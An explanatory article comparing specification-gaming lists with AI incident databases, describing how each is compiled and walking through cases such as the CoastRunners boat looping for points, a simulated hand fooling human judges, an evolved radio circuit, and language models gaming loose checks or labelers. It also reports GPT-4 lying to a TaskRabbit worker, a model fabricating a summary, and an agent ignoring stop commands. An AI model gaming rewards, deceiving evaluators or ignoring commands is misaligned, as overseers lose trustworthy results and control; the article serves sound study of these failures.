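# Specification gaming lists and AI incident databases compared

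## What is a specification gaming list, and what is an AI incident database?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. For instance, a program whose objective is to win points may find a way to collect them without doing the task they were meant to reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also maintains the best-known list of cases, a public spreadsheet whose entries come mostly from simulations, games and artificial evolution.

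An AI incident database is a public record of events in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. One example is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors work largely from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another, which gathers and classifies news stories automatically.

Specification gaming lists and AI incident databases are both meant to help people learn from what has already gone wrong with AI, but their makers go about it very differently. One case from each is probably the quickest way to show how.

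### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the first case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their team had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

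The program, or agent, learned by reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains as repeated trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The agent tries actions, receives a number for them, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the long-run total. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. In CoastRunners, the reward was the game score.

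The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after being knocked over. It steered in a wide circle and timed its laps to hit each target just as it came back. Along the way it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track. Without needing to finish, it achieved an average score 20 percent above that of human players and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

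In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of an objective, the thing a designer wants a system to achieve. The ideal specification is what the designer actually wants, in this case a fast finish. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, here maximising the score. The revealed specification is what the system turns out to do, here circling in a lagoon. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Clark and Amodei thought this was a general problem, since it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do. In this case, the researchers took the proxy from the game rather than writing it themselves.

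Krakovna and colleagues trace the problem to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way as well as for the result. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, that means each position has a fixed value and the shaping reward for a move is the change in value, so a loop back to the starting point earns nothing overall. Targets that reappear break this rule because the agent is rewarded again on every lap of the lagoon.

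Many other cases come from evolutionary search, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares the method to breeding. The scoring rule is called a fitness function, and candidates can exploit it much as the boat exploited the game's points.

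### Reward hacking, and where the fault lies

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the system exploits the reward or score used to train or grade it. The boat race is an example. Specification gaming is the wider term because a person can also state an objective in plain words, with no score, and a system can satisfy the words without doing what the person meant.

Anyone who searches the literature by keyword will find "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" used inconsistently. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, treat the terms as near synonyms, and note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training while others apply it to any exploited evaluation. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates the terms and, a paragraph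 later, lists specification gaming as one of six types of reward hacking.

The same paper restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which is useful because it removes the talk of letter and spirit. Write J_proxy(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) for the total of what the designers really care about. The proxy is "unhackable" if, for any two policies π and π′,

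J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

A proxy is unhackable if doing better on it never means doing worse on the true objective. The CoastRunners score fails this condition. When the policy changes from ordinary racing (π) to circling in the lagoon (π′), the score goes up but the boat stops finishing the race. One such pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, which suggests that the condition is demanding.

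Recent language models also game specifications. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of small tasks and told them that a loose automatic check would look for an answer to every task in the right basic format. One task's description file was empty, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, made up a summary of a nonexistent article. Every frontier model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

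Krakovna distinguishes badly designed objectives from badly implemented ones. The boat race had a badly designed objective, because the scoring code worked as its programmers intended but measured the wrong thing for a race. A Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues describe had the same problem. An agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In the arcade game Q\*bert, the objective was badly implemented. Points were a sensible enough measure of play, but an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of them.

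Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bugs are relevant beyond simulators because the underlying fault is the designer's false assumption. Someone who builds a system to optimise real traffic may likewise assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no bugs to exploit. The distinction between bad design and bad implementation also matters for repairs, since the first requires a new objective and the second a patch. An outsider with only a news story will usually struggle to tell which occurred.

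Calling a behaviour specification gaming takes some judgement, because it requires knowing what the designer wanted. This is easy for the boat race, whose designers published what they wanted. But a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high-scoring strategies would count the boat's behaviour in the lagoon as a success. Krakovna and colleagues put it on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

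### Incident 72

The second case began in October 2017, when a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself with a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. His caption was a good-morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) explains that attackers had used bulldozers before, and the police read the picture and the false caption together. They arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, questioned him for several hours and released him once they realised the mistake.

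The newspaper Haaretz, whose account most other outlets followed, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. According to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017), the police confirmed the mistaken arrest and the release but would neither confirm nor deny the other details.

In the AIID this is incident 72. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The harm here was the construction worker's arrest and some hours of interrogation. The system need not be the only cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, and in this case it would not have. The police could also have prevented the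 arrest by asking someone who reads Arabic, but the software still contributed to it.

A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, that editors attach to an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* has 26 reports, ranging from a Guardian article to a Hacker News thread. Because one incident can have many reports, the number of reports is closer to a measure of publicity than of harm.

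A near miss, which the AIID calls a "near harm", is an event in which an AI system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. The event usually does not count if the robot's own safeguard shuts it down. If an Arabic-speaking officer had read the post and called off the arrest, the mistranslation would have been a near miss, but it probably would not have been recorded because newspapers would have had no story to report.

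Organizations define "incident" differently. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and one that burns them is an accident. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), takes aviation as a model, but the AIID uses "incident" for both kinds of event. The OECD reserves "AI incident" for events that result in actual harm, as it explains in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In practice, harm and near misses can be hard to tell apart. The AIID's *CSETv0*, a set of labels from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 100 incidents. Annotators found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked the other 44 as unclear.

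The cause of the mistranslation is still a matter of guesswork. Facebook apologised and told Gizmodo that its systems had "made an error", but gave no technical cause. Commenters on the 2017 post *“Good morning” considered dangerous*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, proposed several explanations. One pointed to a rare dictionary sense of the Arabic verb, "to attack by morning". Others suspected that the software had confused the word with a similar one, perhaps the verb for "slaughter", which differs by a single letter. In 2023 Pittaras and McGregor used incident 72 as the worked example in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, and inferred that the likely causes were too little training data and a skew in that data. They acknowledge that this is an inference and write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of incidents.

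The bad translation would count as specification gaming only if it scored well on the objective Facebook trained the system to meet. The available guesses suggest instead that the system was simply poor at colloquial Arabic, but nobody outside the company can check.

### The two records side by side

| | The boat race in a gaming list | Incident 72 in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | Researchers, from the account of the team that trained the agent | Editors, from news stories and other public documents |
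| What admits the case | The agent met the stated objective and missed the intended one | A public source alleges harm or near harm and implicates an AI system |
| Knowledge of the cause | Good: the team knew the scoring rule and watched the agent exploit it | Poor: outsiders infer a lack of suitable training data |
| Who came to harm | Nobody | A construction worker, whom police arrested and questioned for several hours |

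The boat race is also in the AI Incident Database (AIID), as *Incident 65*. The entry rests on a single report, OpenAI's own post, and its summary line reads that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", though it is hard to see what the harm was. Atherton and McGregor's current rules presume against including failures that stay inside testing, so an editor today would probably leave the boat race out. The two kinds of collection therefore overlap, but this instance looks like a product of looser earlier rules.

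In CSETv0, both incidents have the label "Specification", which covers any behaviour out of line with the true intentions of a designer or operator. That includes most unwanted behaviour, so counting the 45 of 100 incidents with this label would greatly overstate how much specification gaming the database holds. A second set of labels, applied by machine, distinguishes the two incidents by putting the boat under AI pursuing its own goals and the translation under lack of capability or robustness. Both are also labelled "post-deployment" in this set, although the boat agent was a research experiment with no customers.

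If the two kinds of collection turn out to have little in common apart from the occasional case like this, one explanation is that they hold different kinds of failure. Rudner and Toner think that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system, which would leave subtler and slower ones to appear after deployment. In that case, there is reason to doubt the external validity of the laboratory examples, meaning the extent to which they hold outside the setting that produced them. Reviewers do raise this doubt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two studies of reward hacking in language models and rated the evidence only "weakly plausible", partly because both studies relied on artificial conditions.

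The other explanation is a selection effect, which is a pattern in a collection that comes from how cases got into it rather than how often they occur. A case can enter a gaming list when somebody knows the objective well enough to recognise the loophole. It can enter the AIID when harm, or something close to it, becomes public, and Atherton and McGregor warn that spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented there. A product that games its objective in daily use might never enter either collection, because its users would see an ordinary error and the people who could see the objective might have no reason to publish the case. A small overlap between the two kinds of collection could therefore reflect different failures or different ways of collecting them.

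## How are specification gaming lists compiled, and what do they contain?

Specification gaming lists grew out of stories AI researchers told each other about programs that met their stated objectives in unintended ways. Before 2018, most of these stories spread by word of mouth, and the written collections were small personal lists on various blogs.

One early collection was Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, which he wrote to get readers thinking about how AI systems might misbehave. It included a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, and a simulated cyclist that rode in tiny circles because its trainers rewarded progress towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it. In a third example, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it. Armstrong based this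 example on something Andre and Teller had told the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, investigates the story of a neural network that was supposed to spot tanks in photographs but learned to tell the time of day instead. It concludes that this probably never happened. The essay's section of alternative examples later became one of the main sources for the best-known gaming list. Alex Irpan included several cases in a February 2018 blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. In a Wired article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018), Tom Simonite wrote that Catherine Olsson, then a researcher at Google, kept a "private zoo of AI bugs".

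### Asking researchers for their stories

In March 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues published the first systematic collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the stories are first-hand.

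The organisers also explain why so few of these stories had appeared in print. When evolution exploits a bug, the researcher usually sees a nuisance, fixes it and reruns the experiment, and the paper describes only the rerun. Surprise is subjective too, so it fits badly with the style of a scientific article. If they're right, a search of published papers would have missed most of the cases, so the organisers had to ask researchers for them.

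The organisers included only surprising results, meaning outcomes that differed significantly from what the experimenter expected. This criterion is much broader than specification gaming. Two of the paper's four categories, badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, would normally count as gaming. The other two cover solutions that were better than anyone had thought possible and solutions that resembled those of living things. The organisers think a mismatch between the intended and actual fitness functions is probably the most common surprise in their field. This is an informed impression from practitioners, since nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

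### Krakovna's master list

Victoria Krakovna published her spreadsheet in April 2018 with 30 examples, which she took from these collections and put into a common format. Anyone could submit more through a form, which had brought in another 20 by the time she looked back on the project. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020.

In the post that launched her list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, Krakovna limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She also rejects submissions that are merely surprising. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* is broader and accepts unexpected solutions whether they come from a badly specified goal or from successful optimisation. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, could go on that list but not on Krakovna's.

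What counts as a clear hack is still a judgement call. In one entry, an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge found a way to make a key reappear, but the entry includes a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game. A reader of the launch post also objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and defies it. The definition doesn't require this, and it would be implausible for most of the systems on the list, such as populations of simulated creatures, which don't know what their programmer wanted.

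Krakovna thinks the list is popular largely because it is fun to read. She also credits the standard format, which makes entries easy to cite, and the open form, which keeps the list current and gives contributors a stake in it. The list had taken her only about ten hours, because other people had done the hard work of finding and summarising the cases.

Krakovna used the list mainly to persuade. People who hear about one case of specification gaming tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole, and she found that this reply sounds much weaker after 50 cases. In *The many ways AIs behave badly*, Armstrong similarly stressed that existing agents already behave in these ways, and that the examples are not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. The list also helped Krakovna's research, particularly in separating badly designed objectives from badly implemented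 ones.

For these purposes, an entry only needs to show that something can happen. Nobody compiled the list to estimate how often it does. A collection that spreads because it is fun also tends to attract comic and visual cases, and is unlikely to include duller ones, such as a program that overfits a sales forecast.

Popular examples can also lose accuracy as they are retold. In the original mushroom experiment, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes it, researchers evolved small networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks could ignore the objects and reverse whatever had happened last. The researchers noticed this and randomised the order. Krakovna's spreadsheet describes the system as a classifier that learned nothing from its "input images". In Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That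 Gamed The System* (2018), it had become an AI for identifying toxic mushrooms that proved unreliable in the real world, a product that does not appear in the original account.

### Sorting the entries by setting

One copy of the spreadsheet, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. A web index stored it in April 2024, but the newest source it cites is from 2021, so the contents are probably from around then. A second copy has 69 entries and cites sources up to 2023. Its page has the slightly misleading heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which refers to a related problem where the objective is sound but the system learns to pursue something else.

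Sorting both copies by where the system was running gives these counts:

| Setting | Copy with sources to 2021 | Copy with sources to 2023 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 29 | 30 | Creatures bred for speed grow tall and fall over |
| Game | 22 | 22 | A program pauses Tetris indefinitely |
| Software task | 6 | 10 | An image classifier infers labels from where files sit on the hard drive |
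| Physical hardware | 4 | 3 | A line-following robot reverses along the straight to avoid a bend |
| Released product | 1 | 4 | Computer-controlled pilots in Elite Dangerous acquire excessively powerful weapons |
| Total | 62 | 69 | |

In the older copy, 51 of the 62 entries (82 percent) involve simulations or games. Longterm Wiki describes the list as hundreds of "real-world examples", but the number is wrong and "real-world" is misleading for most entries.

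Some placements are debatable. "Game" here means something people play for its own sake. Researchers built the hide-and-seek arena, the football environment and the learned imitation of Doom for experiments, so these count as simulations. The mushroom networks also count as simulations, because the original experiment was closer to artificial life than to image classification. A molecule-design program in the later copy is included too, because its score depends partly on a simulation.

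The entries don't make clear whether four of the robots were real machines: a Lego stacker, an arm pushing an object, an arm with a disabled gripper and the soccer player. The table treats them all as simulations. Counting all four as hardware instead would double the hardware count in the older copy to eight and leave 47 entries, still about three quarters, in simulations and games. One man's Roomba vacuum cleaner counts as hardware rather than as a product because he had connected it to his own neural network. He penalised it for hitting its bumpers, so it learned to drive backwards, since it had no bumpers on the back.

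Elite Dangerous, an online space game, appears to be the only released commercial product in the older copy. A possible exception is an evolution game in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. That entry comes from a developer's update notes, and it is unclear whether players ever had the faulty version. It counts as a game in the table.

The Elite Dangerous case, the one case that clearly comes from a released product, is also a weak example of specification gaming, because it may be an ordinary software bug. The entry relies on a 2016 story from the games site Kotaku, which attributes the weapons to a networking fault that let the computer-controlled pilots merge the properties of different weapons. Nobody identifies an objective that the pilots were maximising. The later copy lists the type of system as "unknown" and gives the misspecified goal as playing the game.

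The credits in the older copy show that a few sources supplied many of the entries. Fourteen of the 62 came from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* and ten came through Branwen, together well over a third of the list. Jan Leike, a co-author of Krakovna's 2020 article, supplied another five, four of which concern reward models in Atari games. Anonymous users of the form supplied four. The mix of settings therefore depends a good deal on what a few people happened to study and read.

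### How four of the examples work

The word "hack" covers quite different mechanisms.

One example of a physics bug comes from Robert Feldt's 1997 work evolving control software for the equipment that stops planes on an aircraft carrier's deck. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake. A good score required low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspect the simulator. Its force calculation could only hold numbers up to a certain size, beyond which they rolled over to zero. Software could therefore get a perfect score by braking with enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero but which would presumably have killed a real pilot.

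Simulators also use shortcuts to save computing time, and these can be exploited even when every number is in range. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the floor between calculations. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the time steps were calculated and increased the damping on contact with the floor.

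In the second mechanism, the system fools a human judge. Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a reward function by hand, so in 2017 they had people compare pairs of short video clips and pick the one closer to the goal. In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The judges' approval was the only training signal, so an apparent grasp earned the same reward as a real one. The team fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

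People are too slow to judge everything an agent does in training, so researchers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgements and let the agent learn from those predictions. This gives the agent another thing to exploit, because the reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to its training data. An agent searching for high reward is likely to find behaviour that the model scores too highly. In the Atari detective game Private Eye, a reward model gave credit for moves that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't, and the agent ended up repeatedly looking left and right.

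The same spreadsheet includes a starker example, in which a robot arm was meant to push a green object onto a red marker. The researchers trained a classifier on images of success and failure and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The arm instead moved into a peculiar position without completing the task, and the classifier returned a probability of 1.0 because its training images had included no failures of that sort. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such errors. This seems likely to take a long time, since each correction covers only the failures that somebody has noticed.

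In the fourth example, which involves a real circuit, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They used a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in many ways, and deliberately left out capacitors, which would normally set the frequency. The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, for getting close to 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping the frequency steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping about.

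The circuit that the experimenters had evolved was a radio. The metal tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The fitness test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, which was short enough that the picked-up signal could look steady. This is probably the best evidence on the list that specification gaming is not just a quirk of badly written simulators, because the circuit exploited real physics that the designers had not considered. Still, it was a laboratory experiment that affected only the experimenters.

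### Language models join the lists

The later copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet adds nine entries and drops two, the ones about the mushrooms and the Roomba. Both copies lack the skin-cancer classifier that Hackaday described in 2018, which had learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignancy. The mushroom and skin-cancer entries may have been removed because the models exploited patterns in data rather than loopholes in an objective, but this is a guess.

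Six of the nine additions are language models. One of these, a summariser, fits the old pattern well. Its only training reward was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and it wrote gibberish that scored highly. Another addition, an image generator, also fits the pattern well. When asked for five tigers, it produced a picture containing the words "five tigers".

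The entries from released products are less convincing. In two of them, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatens a user and insists that a past date is still to come. In another, Meta's Galactica, a model meant to help scientists write papers, invents fake ones. The later copy has separate fields for the intended goal and the misspecified goal, a structure that Peter Vamplew helped to introduce. For the Bing entries, the misspecified goal is to output the most likely next word. By that standard, almost any bad answer from a language model would count as specification gaming. Two other entries record that models tended to agree with their users' views or expressed a willingness to seek power when researchers questioned them. These findings may be important, but they are hard to call clear hacks.

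*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues including Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, is the August 2026 successor to the collection on digital evolution. It presents 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources, some with extra details from the people involved. At least six were already on Krakovna's list, including the boat race, the grasping hand and the evolved radio, so the new collection is partly a better-documented version of the old one. It also has an online repository where other researchers can submit cases.

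The paper focuses on surprises that researchers came across while working on something else, and mostly leaves out tests designed to see whether a model would deceive or coerce anyone. It makes one exception, for a safety evaluation in which GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers supplied the account, suggested hiring someone and typed the messages, although GPT-4 did make up the excuse that it had a vision impairment. Press reports had wrongly presented this as a machine hiring a human on its own initiative.

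Like its predecessor, the collection includes successes, so it is not purely a gaming list. The new cases of gaming show old mechanisms in newer systems. Julien Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required, to fill an archive with every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments listing skills its code didn't use, and the second included those skills in its labels, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code. The case resembles that of the grasping hand, except that the judge was a machine.

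Language models can also make a conventional agent better at finding loopholes. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used one to build a reward for progress in NetHack, a dungeon game, and then set their agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time without leaving the first level. The agent had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made every monster keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, which the game's success check counted as finding the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led theirs to explore more of the game.

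Dharna and colleagues take such cases as evidence that large pretrained models can "supercharge" older failures. One of their examples is more mixed. An OpenAI agent that had learned Minecraft from videos of human players found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory, and it earned the reward without crafting anything. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games didn't exploit the glitch, apparently because it better understood how people make basic tools. More human data of the right kind may therefore reduce gaming, and 26 hand-picked stories aren't enough to tell which effect is more common.

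Even the newest of these collections holds only part of the evidence about language models, because Dharna and colleagues mostly exclude deliberate tests, which supply much of that evidence. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a progression from simple exploits like those on Krakovna's list to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. However, he finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often. Answering that question requires knowing how many times a model could have cheated, which a list of anecdotes doesn't record.

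## How are incident databases compiled, and what do they contain?

Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, several months after Krakovna published her gaming list. The two projects shared at least one contributor, Catherine Olsson, who kept the "private zoo of AI bugs" and whom the AIID lists among the people who have supplied many of its incidents. McGregor, however, wanted a record of harm outside the laboratory. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them.

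He hoped that companies and governments would supply much of this record, but eight years later few do. Companies know most about their own failures, but an opposing lawyer could obtain a frank written account of a harm and use it in court. Governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than evidence that might increase the liabilities of powerful firms. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to the authorities, but only for the most serious cases. Public incident databases therefore still depend mostly on the press.

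### From a court filing to an incident ID

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. AI had made up some of the motion's legal citations. Opposing lawyers noticed the errors, and on 18 April a senior partner apologised to the judge in a letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). News outlets reported the story on 21 April.

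Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which encourages people to do so even when they doubt that it qualifies. Editors also look for cases themselves. In both cases, someone first enters the full text of a news story as a report, with its author and date. An editor then searches the existing incidents for the same names, places and distinctive phrases. If the event is already in the database, the editor files the report under that incident's ID.

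If the event is new, the editor decides whether it qualifies. Besides a causal role for AI and some harm or near miss, Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence, which can be a single good source. Legal errors usually qualify only once they are filed. If someone at Sullivan & Cromwell had caught the false citations in a private draft, editors would normally have treated them as a product error and left them out.

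The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and lists who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* gives the date as 9 April, when the firm filed the motion, not the day the press found out. It names the developers only as "Generative AI developers", because editors are not allowed to guess whose tool a firm used. The harmed parties include the court, the liquidators and the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, whose own AI-assisted brief is the subject of incident 1555. An editor probably wrote the entry more than two months after the filing, because incident 1551, which has a lower number, concerns an event on 17 June.

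Incident 1558 has three reports, from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian, along with a link to the firm's letter. If the judge punished the firm, the news would go under the same ID. Atherton and McGregor treat lawsuits, recalls and apologies as later stages of the original event, so a long-running story remains one incident.

By 2022, submissions that described a danger but no event had accumulated in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) called the definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that a risk has to be realised before it counts. The AIID now files submissions about unrealised risks separately as "issues". For example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to some attack would be an issue. Most entries on a gaming list would also not count as incidents, because they describe risks that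 have not been realised.

### The same case in the OECD monitor

The OECD monitor uses language models for most of the work that editors do at the AIID. It gets its news from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into events. About 1,000 of these events a day have AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".

According to the OECD, a small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. The models then classify each news article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that looks like an incident in summary becomes a hazard if two of its three articles look like hazards.

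A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three articles, with preference for the highest-ranked outlets in each country. The system also finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor's entry for the law firm, OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), gives the date of the news coverage, 21 April, and lists the affected stakeholders only as "Business". It also includes a machine-written explanation that the case is an incident because the false citations misled the court and breached legal and professional standards. The explanation refers to the system's "malfunction or misuse" without specifying which. The entry is adequate for finding the story again, but the AIID's version is much more useful for learning who was affected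 and when.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a court ruling on Sullivan & Cromwell in the summer could easily have produced a second entry. In the AIID, coverage of the ruling would have been another report under incident 1558. The monitor's totals may therefore count long-running stories more than once.

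The OECD listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Its methodology page gives the daily intake as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. Even the lower figure is about six times the AIID's recent rate of 1.6 a day.

The OECD monitor's wider admission rule accounts for some of this difference. Its September entries include a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, which AIID editors would normally exclude because nothing had yet happened. Another entry concerns AI agents that developed opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments. Newspaper coverage is apparently enough to get a laboratory result into the monitor, but would not normally be enough for the AIID.

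The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is broader in another way. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found entries there for smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and for a copyright lawsuit over training data. They object that the smog did not result from any use of AI. Their objection seems right if the aim is to study how AI systems fail, though a record of controversies has other uses.

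### Three months of new incidents

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incident IDs that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. The examples below come from the incident titles, most of which describe allegations or press reports.

| Theme | New IDs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Scammers used a fake image of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee |
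| Political and civic influence operations | 25 | Accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about US AI policy |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 | Sullivan & Cromwell filed its faulty motion |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A Waymo robotaxi obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | Two men in Spain made and shared sexual images of 22 women |
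| Privacy, identity, reputation and other synthetic media | 12 | A fake image misled South Korean authorities searching for an escaped wolf |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | ChatGPT discouraged a man from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism |
| Agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | An AI agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop |
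| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 | Florida police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices |
| Total | 148 | |

Scams, influence operations and sexual images make up 64 of the 148 IDs. In most of these cases the AI system did what its user wanted. A program that clones a voice well enough to fool a victim's mother has met its objective, so the case does not belong on a gaming list, however harmful it is. The influence group includes two exceptions, in which chatbots wrongly told people that authentic wartime footage or photographs were fake or came from somewhere else.

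The pattern extends beyond these three months. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to relabel the AIID's records, and it classifies about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2 percent as pre-deployment. The second figure may be a little low, since machine labelling also classified the boat race as post-deployment.

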